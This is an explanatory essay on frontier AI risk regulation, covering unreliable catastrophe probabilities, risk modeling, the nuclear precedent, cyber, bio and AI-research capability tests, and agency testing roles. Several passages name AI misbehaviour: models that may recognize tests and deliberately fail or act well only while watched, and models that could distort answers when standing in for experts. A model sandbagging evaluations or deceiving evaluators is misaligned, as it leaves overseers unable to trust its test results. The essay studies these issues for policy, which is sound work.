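In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn such doubts into a systematic argument. They start from the principle that a state that restricts what people may do should have reasons those people can examine. They argue that a probability counts as such a reason only if someone can explain where it came from, and they then consider three possible origins.

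Insurers estimate probabilities from records of past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and the proposed comparisons, such as the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species, differ from AI in too many ways to provide a rate. Astronomers use theory to calculate the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no such theory exists for advanced AI. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe therefore rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that looks like a measurement.

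Forecasters' judgment can be reliable when they get feedback, but rare events give almost none. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.01 percent. Even if the first is right, a century has a 37 percent chance of passing without a catastrophe, so 100 years without one would do little to show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore these numbers and choose measures useful whether the risk is large or negligible.

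Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the more basic objection that "AI" is too imprecise a term to be given a probability. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is, and the hazard here is "AI". He also asks which outcomes count as similarly bad to extinction. Better definitions can fix some of this, but the tournament's participants still disagreed about the probability even though its 10-percent-of-humanity rule is clear enough for anyone to apply.

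One good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that regulators in other fields, including nuclear safety and terrorism, use expert judgment. Another is that their argument also applies to low estimates, since an official who allows a model's release because they consider the danger speculative is relying on an estimate too. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this problem by recommending measures that make sense at any level of risk, such as better defenses against cyberattack. But some decisions depend on how large the risk is. For example, halting a training run would be an obvious precaution if the risk were one in ten, but a costly mistake if it were one in a billion.

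Rough numbers can also help people decide how much effort to put into reducing a risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on extinction. Yet in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation requires an estimate of the reduction but not of the total probability. It may be a sound guide for mathematicians, but a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether a company had met a limit.

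Russell's reply that the gap is too wide for errors to matter assumes that the estimates of 10 or 25 percent contain at least some information, which he himself doubts. Asked under oath for a scientifically reliable percentage, he said it was "very difficult", partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He said he didn't know where one widely quoted figure of 25 percent came from, except that it was a best guess.

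Russell's argument about the burden of proof still holds, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate, but experience alone can't realistically meet that burden. To be 95 percent confident from the record alone that a yearly risk is below p, one needs about 3/p years without an event. For his limit of one in 100 million, that is 300 million years. Only a theory of how the system works could justify such a figure. Russell accepts this and wants developers to build AI that they can prove safe. Whether one sees his limit as a demand for better engineering or as a ban depends on whether one thinks such designs are feasible.

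### Why risk modelers can't yet build a total

Analysts can also build up the total probability from risk models that follow each danger step by step, instead of asking people to estimate it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance discussed how far this approach can go. They focused on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on parts of loss of control. Many of the participants build such models and want regulators to use them, which makes their doubts somewhat more credible.

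The most basic difficulty with AI risk models is validating them. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the models would defeat their purpose, which is to help prevent one.

Analysts can still check individual steps of a risk model. In an *uplift study*, researchers give some novice hackers access to an AI model and measure how much better they do on a challenge than novices without it. The result can confirm or correct the estimate for one step, but it doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack or how the victims would respond. Evidence of uplift will also become harder to gather from real incidents, because criminals are adopting AI in ways that outsiders can't see, and there will soon be few unassisted attacks for comparison.

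The second obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues report that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed catalogs of attack methods. A total that leaves out some scenarios is too low by an unknown amount. The workshop concluded that many current methods may produce only lower bounds, while regulators who set thresholds need upper bounds.

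A lower bound on the total risk could still justify stopping a developer, though never clearing one. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per decade. If the listed scenarios add up to 2 percent, and the individual estimates are sound, the developer is over the limit, because adding the missing scenarios can only raise the total. If they add up to 0.3 percent, the developer hasn't shown that it meets the limit, because the missing scenarios could contribute any amount.

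The last main obstacle is correlation. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A risk model with n uncertain quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five quantities have 10 pairs and 10 have 45. Most current risk models avoid the problem by assuming the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

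Assuming that risks are independent can greatly change the estimate. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an AI model has a 10 percent chance of being good enough for each. The chance that it can do all three is one in 1,000 if the skills are independent, but one in 10 if the model always has either all of them or none. Estimating the correlations would solve this in principle, but each estimate is itself uncertain, and together they can add more uncertainty than they remove.

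The participants also worried about who would supply the numbers. Few people understand both AI and a field such as virology, and interviewing them formally is slow and expensive. Some researchers now ask AI models to stand in for the experts. The models' answers often agree with those of human experts, but the method is circular because it uses AI to assess AI. A more capable model might also have reasons to distort its answers.

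Workshop participants still saw a use for numbers, but they expected the field to need several models rather than a single unified one, as in climate science. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard as more effective, and that ranking may be all a regulator needs to choose between safeguards. Participants also thought that combining many weak sources could give estimates correct to an order of magnitude. Such estimates would be too coarse to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one, but if the coverage problem were solved, they would be more than precise enough for a gap as wide as the one Russell describes.

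### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators have faced the same question. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of two techniques that are now standard. A *fault tree* starts from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backward through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forward through the safety systems that might or might not stop it. Engineers assign a probability to each branch and then combine the probabilities.

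Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. The executive summary also gave the public an overall comparison, in which 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite was. Supporters of nuclear power widely quoted this comparison.

The Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the methods and recommended using them more widely. But the reviewers could not tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low, and they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also found that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff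 to keep using the methods where the data were good enough.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open, cooling water leaked away, and the operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of large pipes, but the *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and human error contributed a great deal to the danger. The study identified the sources of risk better than it estimated the total.

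This episode reasonably supports the case for separate triggers. Experts could not defend one overall figure even for nuclear reactors, which are much better understood than AI, and the regulator kept the component estimates but dropped the total. But the Commission did so after its analysts had built a complete model and outsiders had audited it. Most of the AI companies discussed earlier have not built such a model, so a review like Lewis's would have no overall figure to criticize. Nuclear regulators also returned to overall limits later, when they adopted numerical safety goals.

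The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports the objection that AI is too new, too changeable and too general in its uses for limits like those in aviation. Some experts replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair answer about novelty, but it doesn't address generality, because a reactor does one job in one place and has a list of parts.

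### Whether a single domain escapes the objection

If these problems rule out a credible estimate of the total probability, they should also rule out many estimates of individual risks. A biological risk model, for example, also has an incomplete list of scenarios, and it can't be validated against outcomes because there has never been a mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed pathogen.

Correlation is a bigger problem within a domain than between domains. Analysts multiply probabilities along the steps of an attack, and wrongly assuming that the steps are independent can make the product wrong by a factor of 100, as in the three-step example. Between domains, they add probabilities instead, and the chance that at least one of several catastrophes occurs can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however closely the catastrophes are linked. If analysts had trustworthy upper limits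 for biology, cyberattack and loss of control, they could therefore add those limits to get an upper limit on the chance of at least one of the three, without estimating any correlation between them.

Some risk domains have more evidence than others. Ordinary cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts have some records for estimating their likelihood, but none for an attack on an unprecedented scale. They have almost no records for loss of control. Lack of evidence is therefore a much better reason to treat unprecedented harms differently from frequent ones than to treat the total differently from single domains.

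One drawback of adding the estimates is that the least understood domain dominates the total. Suppose analysts put the chance of catastrophe over a decade at 0.1 to 0.3 percent for cyberattack, 0.05 to 1 percent for biology, and 0.001 to 20 percent for loss of control. The total runs from about 0.15 to 21 percent. Almost all of that range comes from loss of control, and a regulator who saw only the total would lose a fairly useful estimate for cyberattack. This is a good reason to publish the separate estimates, but the total is still worth including because its width shows that, on these figures, nobody could say whether the combined risk was tolerable.

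*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds while risk estimates remain unreliable, and using those estimates as one of several considerations in setting the thresholds. This only partly avoids the need to estimate risk, because setting each threshold still requires a guess about it. For loss of control, that guess rests on the same thin evidence as the estimate it replaces.

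### Whether silence avoids assuming a total

Releasing a model means accepting some risk, even if no one writes down how much. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that may in effect accept a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. A government that allows the release in effect accepts the same increase.

A rough calculation can show what probability of catastrophe a government has implicitly assumed. Suppose it expects a new model to bring benefits worth $100 billion and values the damage from a catastrophe at $100 trillion. If it weighs the two and approves the model, it has acted as though the added chance of catastrophe were below one in 1,000. Officials might never have discussed that number, and it might alarm them.

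There is still a case for not giving a number, because a stated number can do harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company that can't sell its product until it shows a risk below one in 100 million will look for an analyst who can show it, and with so little data, nobody could easily prove the analyst wrong. The summary of the *Reactor Safety Study* shows how persuasive a poorly supported number can be. The experts at the OECD meeting added that numbers can hide value judgments, since the answer to "how safe is safe enough?" depends partly on what risk people are willing to accept.

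A regulator that declines to state a total probability avoids giving false assurance, but it still makes an assumption about that total. Publishing a range with reasons would let people see what the regulator had assumed, and would be less likely to give false assurance than a single figure. The ranges would be embarrassingly wide at present, which may be one reason so few officials offer them.

### Whether an upper bound is easier to defend

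To enforce a limit, a regulator only needs good grounds for believing that the risk is below it, not an exact figure. Sometimes there is a convincing argument for an upper bound on the risk even when nobody could defend a best estimate.

The 1946 report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* ended the fear that a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. In it, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that burning nitrogen could release with the energy that the hot air would radiate away. At any temperature they thought a bomb could reach, the air would lose more energy than the reaction released, so the reaction would die out. They chose assumptions that favored ignition throughout and didn't need to estimate any probabilities, though they still called for further work. The argument succeeded because the disaster could happen in only one way,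 and a tested theory described it.

AI developers can make a weaker version of the same argument. If a model can neither perform nor help people with a step that every version of an attack requires, it adds almost nothing to the risk of that attack, however many people attempt it. A capability test can support an upper bound on that added risk without estimating how many terrorists there are or what they intend. The argument fails if the tests missed something the model can do, or if attackers can get around the missing step. It also stops working once models can perform the step, which is when a regulator most needs a bound.

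For more capable models, analysts can replace each uncertain number with a pessimistic one. Suppose at most 50 groups a year would attempt a certain attack, and no more than one in 1,000 would succeed even with AI's help. The yearly chance of a success is then at most 5 percent. This ceiling is defensible, but it is 50,000 times higher than a limit of one in a million. To lower it, the analysts would have to defend less pessimistic numbers, which would restart the argument about evidence.

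All of these bounds cover only scenarios that someone has thought of. To bound the total probability, a regulator would have to add an allowance for unlisted scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues found no objective test of when a list is long enough. The allowance would be the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. An upper bound on the total is therefore defensible for a model too weak to contribute much to any disaster, but no method described here can yet provide one for the most capable models.

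A regulator can confirm that a developer has stayed within every separate trigger without knowing whether the combined annual chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in 50. It would also be unable to see the total rising as companies release more models, each within its limits. The EU Code's requirement that overall risk be acceptable is hard to enforce because regulators can't tell what the overall risk is.

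## Are tests in one domain easier to run and to trust?

Testers can watch an AI model try to break into a computer network, but nobody can measure the total probability of an AI catastrophe. Defenders of separate triggers rely heavily on this difference. A good domain test gives every model the same task and produces a score that two observers would agree on. Testers can also rebuild the same setting for the next model. They can't test for a catastrophe this way, because nobody can run repeated trials of one and count the results.

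The advantage varies a great deal between domains. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert the companies' differently worded triggers into common limits that outsiders could check. They got furthest with cyberattack, where they had a good test and enough data for a rough estimate of harm. For biological weapons, the same method produced no number. For AI systems that carry out AI research, they measured the speed of progress instead of trying to estimate harm.

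### A simulated network with 32 steps

The best public cyber test for this purpose is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections, built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The AI model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the usual procedure, in which each model gets 10 attempts and up to 100 million *tokens* (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so all 10 cost less than $1,000.

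Anterola and colleagues collected the scores up to April 2026. Later scores come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
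| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with a tenth of the usual tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models | Mid-2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

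The average number of steps rose for well over a year before any model finished, which gave some warning that completions were coming. Mythos Preview's success rate apparently doubled between its two scores, although its name stayed the same. A rule that required a test only at the first release would have missed the change.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. Two successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 56 percent, and six with about 26 to 88 percent, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could be partly luck.

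Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero. They would apply this rule to the lower end of a confidence interval so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards. But the lower end of the interval they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run would still trigger them. The larger danger is that a capable model fails every attempt by chance and doesn't trigger the safeguards. A model that completes the attack once in 20 attempts on average has a 60 percent chance of failing all 10 attempts. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 8 percent, at five times the cost.

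Performance improved by up to 59 percent as the token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million, and showed no sign of leveling off. A score of zero means that the model failed within the token limit tested, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens.

### A harder network, and how quickly models solved it

The Last Ones is an easy target compared with real networks. It has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers planted a route through it. AISI therefore built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it had achieved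 the best result on The Last Ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74 percent, so chance doesn't explain the jump. But AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

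These results support the claim that domain tests are easy to run, but they also show that a trigger may give little warning. On this network, scores went from complete failure to complete success with no model in between, and the speed of progress surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The EU Code requires companies to forecast when a model will pass their next tier, which is hard when scores jump like this.

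### From a test score to dollars of harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to work out what a score on The Last Ones means for the world. They divided cybercrime into 10 kinds of attack and used the same formula for each:

added harm per year = extra attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, is one example. The researchers assumed that there would be 80 million attempts a year without AI and that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent of the added attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. The researchers calculated the other kinds the same way.

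| Kind of attack | Extra attacks per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| E-mail fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
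| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four rarer, more advanced kinds | | | | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

They compared this total with a limit of $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. By their numbers, public access to the model causes about 68 times that much harm.

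The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own guesses. Only two have outside support. The yearly cost of cybercrime comes from a separate estimate of $500 billion, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60 percent success rate against large firms comes from Mythos Preview's results on the simulated network, which it completed in six of 10 attempts. The researchers chose the number of existing attacks, the success rates and the costs so that the 10 kinds would add up to $500 billion, and they guessed how many extra attacks AI would cause.

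The calculation omits some large effects. It assumes AI doesn't help defenders, although companies already use it to find and fix weaknesses. It also leaves out any improvement in attacks that criminals would have made anyway. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, this alone would add $16 billion.

The test score has little effect on the total. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because nearly three-quarters of the harm comes from simple crimes that the test doesn't measure. A regulator who took these figures seriously would want a trigger for phishing and fraud at least as much as one for breaking into networks. Anterola and colleagues reply that their trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures, because going from no completions to some is reason enough for stronger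 safeguards.

The researchers are confident in only one conclusion, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This conclusion is fairly robust. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. If better defenses cancel all the harm from the simpler attacks, about $18 billion remains. The researchers also estimated the success rate against large firms another way and got 8 percent instead of 60, which lowers the total to about $52 billion. The added harm falls below $1 billion, to about $0.55 billion, only if all three changes apply together.

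The conclusion is so robust partly because the $1 billion threshold is low. SB 53 applies that threshold to a single incident, while the total here adds up millions of small crimes over a year. A billion dollars is only 0.2 percent of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime losses, so any technology that increased those losses by more than 0.2 percent, as e-mail probably did, would exceed the limit.

The other conclusions are much weaker. If only vetted customers had access, the model would add about $0.3 billion in harm, which is below the reference. But this estimate depends on a guess that vetting would remove more than 99 percent of the harm, and the researchers describe it as a target for auditors to check.

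### Biological misuse, where the formula has no data

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, and could not defend a value for any of its terms. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often they succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical, so experts have to imagine how well an attacker would do.

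The researchers also looked for a biological equivalent of The Last Ones: a test on which models could still improve, that outsiders had validated, and that covered an attack from beginning to end. No test met all three conditions. Models already score near the maximum on one set of written questions about biological threats. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. These tests mostly measure knowledge, but several obstacles to a real attack are physical or depend on hands-on laboratory skill.

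Suppose, as a simplified example, that someone has a 20 percent chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge and then a 1 percent chance of managing the practical work. The overall chance of success is 0.2 percent. An AI model that removed the knowledge barrier completely would raise that chance fivefold, but only to 1 percent. A model that also raised the chance of practical success to 10 percent would increase the overall chance 50-fold, to 10 percent. A written test could miss the difference between the two models.

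Researchers can measure practical help only by watching people work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biological tasks. About half, chosen at random, could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the work, although those with AI tended to get further. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

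A reanalysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND weakens the conclusion many readers drew from this, that the need for hands-on skill protects the public from novices with chatbots. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the planning right, and 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, a rate of 21 percent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 41 percent.

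So the chatbots' bad advice explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial was probably right about mid-2025 models, but it is a poor guide to the models people use now. A laboratory trial takes months, and developers release better models before the results are out, whereas AISI can test a new model on a simulated network within days.

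Computer-based studies are quicker than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a scientific background for written questions and 47 people with a scientific background for longer programming tasks. Such studies can keep up with new models more easily, but they leave out the practical work that made the laboratory trial informative.

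### Triggers that fire because a test was inconclusive

Companies still have to decide whether each new model has crossed their biological thresholds, and several times they have declared a threshold crossed because they couldn't rule it out. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and kept that status for later models. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" level for biology, but treated the model as though it had. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its equivalent threshold.

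Precaution makes sense when a mistaken release could do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. But it weakens the claim that companies can trust domain tests, since the company applied the trigger because its test was inconclusive. It also makes the trigger less informative. Once a company has assumed that one model crosses the threshold, it will probably assume the same of every stronger model, and outsiders can't tell whether the danger has grown.

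The wording of the thresholds is part of the problem. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training. The company has said it is hard to be confident whether a model meets this threshold. It has also said that many existing models already meet its higher threshold if the text is read literally, and that it will probably revise the text. Even with a better test, the company would still have to decide how much help is significant.

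Anthropic's trials of its own models show how weak the evidence can be near a threshold. The company had decided in advance to treat a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and the company gave no margins of error, so the 1.97 result doesn't by itself show that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold.

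### What companies measure when they can't measure harm

If AI systems could do most AI research themselves, new models might arrive faster than society could prepare for them. Anterola and colleagues judged that nobody could estimate the harm from this, because it has never happened, so they looked for a measurable sign that it had begun. OpenAI's threshold refers to a model that speeds up progress fivefold for several months, Anthropic's to a doubling of the rate of progress, and Google's to progress that is "substantially accelerating". The proposed common trigger is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

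The companies' versions are more similar than they look. Doubling the rate of progress for a year produces 12 extra months of progress, as does multiplying it by five for three months, which gives 15 months' worth in three.

To measure progress, the researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index:

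- **Earlier trend:** from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose 16 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year.
- **Recent progress:** from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, it rose 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year.
- **Ratio:** 43.6 / 16.4 is about 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

By the same reasoning, those 134 days contained about seven extra months of progress, a little over half of what the trigger requires. This estimate is clearer than most of the biological evidence, and anyone with the scores can check it. But the trend depends on just two models, and the researchers read the scores off a chart.

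The trigger also fires late, because a model's score reflects the research that produced it, which took place before that model could help. The score doesn't show why progress sped up either, since a company might have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues respond that faster progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, because it increases every other risk from AI.

That answer is reasonable, but it changes the kind of test, because an index of general ability covers all domains. One of the most workable of the three triggers is therefore much closer to a limit on overall capability than to a domain test. The method's success counts against the idea that regulators must always measure one danger at a time.

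METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct approach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A randomized comparison is better evidence of cause than a trend line, but this was a pilot on a single task, and a company's overall progress also depends on computing power and on choosing the right problems.

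Loss of control is harder still, because researchers don't agree on what it is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use. The EU Code's definition covers cases where people might regain control, while the *International AI Safety Report*, a large expert review, reserves the term for cases with no clear way to do so. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of severity, from minor deviations that people can easily contain to permanent disasters such as human extinction.

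They offer no probabilities or capability thresholds, because researchers know too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They recommend limits on where people use an AI system, what it can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a power company might let a system read data from the grid but not operate switches. Officials could enforce that kind of limit without testing the model.

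### How far a score can be trusted

Even an accurate test of capability doesn't measure risk. AISI warns that its results don't show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But two models with similar scores might both be dangerous.

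Cyber has the advantage that real events can help settle such arguments. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations in a month. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. These cases confirm that AI systems can do harm outside a simulation, but they don't show how much harm a given test score implies.

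Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones. AISI has a separate set of short cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a task models can complete reliably. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI now limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate the estimate. The limit keeps scores comparable over the years, but it understates what models can do, so a safety trigger based on those scores could fire too late.

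A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a trigger, since a perfect score means the model is at least that capable, but not whether it has reached the next tier, where safeguards should be stricter. Each tier therefore needs a harder test than the one below it, and AISI's experience suggests that models may saturate a new test in less than a year.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Anterola and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for Opus 4.6's weaker result in Anthropic's biological trials. The problem affects low scores much more than high ones, because a model can deliberately fail to break into a network but can't fake a success. Testers can therefore trust a result that sets off a capability trigger more than one that clears the model.

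The problem is worse for loss of control, where the main question is often how a model will behave. A model that detects the test could behave well until it is over, so a reassuring result might be very weak evidence of how the model will behave afterward.

### Dangers without a good test

Relying on domain tests can leave gaps in coverage, because companies may write clear triggers for the dangers they can test and vague ones, or none, for the rest. Anterola and colleagues chose cyber, biology and automated AI research because the main companies track them. They leave out harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU Code, and discuss loss of control mainly as something that faster AI research would make worse.

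Still, the availability of tests explains only part of the pattern. Biology has well-established triggers despite its poor tests, probably because the possible harm is so great. Cyber has good tests, yet Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but set no threshold for it. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February, while OpenAI kept a trigger that GPT-5.5 then crossed.

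The effect is clearer within a domain, where the largest danger can go untested even if the domain has a trigger. Biological tests concentrate on knowledge, which is easy to examine, and often on novices, who are easier to recruit than experts. The higher thresholds concern experts and entirely new threats, and OpenAI has not yet published a test for its highest biological level. In cyber, The Last Ones measures attacks on weakly defended companies but not the phishing and fraud that account for most of the estimated harm.

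Defenders can reply that a partial set of working triggers is better than none. Tests on a simulated network can't measure manipulation, but that is no reason to ignore a model that breaks into networks. If the proposed cyber trigger had applied to every company in April 2026, it would have fired for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and no one would have had to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Waiting for equally good tests in every domain would have meant going without that protection. An assessor who wanted an overall estimate would also need these tests, because their results are among the few reliable inputs available.

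The reply is convincing as long as nobody treats the untested dangers as safe. A company whose model passes three tests may have a strong incentive to announce that the model is safe, and customers and officials may believe it. Regulators could make this less likely by requiring each company to publish, alongside its scores, the serious risks it has no adequate test for and what it is doing about them in the meantime.

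## Should specialists in each domain set that domain's limit?

A virologist knows where beginners usually fail when growing a pathogen, a network engineer knows which alarms an intruder would set off, and a weapons physicist knows which facts about nuclear material are secret. Because almost nobody knows all three, defenders of separate triggers conclude that each domain's specialists should decide when a model is dangerous in that domain.

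*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that different government departments may hold information about different kinds of risk, which could make it easier for regulators to estimate risk domain by domain. Information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about how many people want to cause harm and how capable those people are.

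Setting a limit involves designing a test, estimating how much harm a given result implies, and deciding how much harm is tolerable. Knowing a domain well qualifies a person to design the test and to do part of the estimating, but it gives them very little of what they need to decide how much harm is tolerable.

### How governments divide the testing

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided AI testing among federal agencies. It gave the central role to the US AI Safety Institute, an office of the Commerce Department (a different body from Britain's AISI).

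| Domain | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | US AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| **Nuclear and radiological** | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| **Chemical and biological** | US AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute, to plan together |
| **AI acting on its own** | US AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

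The Department of Energy was an obvious choice for nuclear risk because it includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes both as leading the work on such risks. No department had decades of secret experience with AI systems that act on their own, so the argument from existing expertise is weakest for loss of control.

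The memorandum also required agencies to send their results to the institute within 30 days. The institute had to report to the President at least once a year on the findings and on whether any model needed further safeguards. So one office would have seen results from every domain, but the testing provisions did not specify how much risk any agency should accept.

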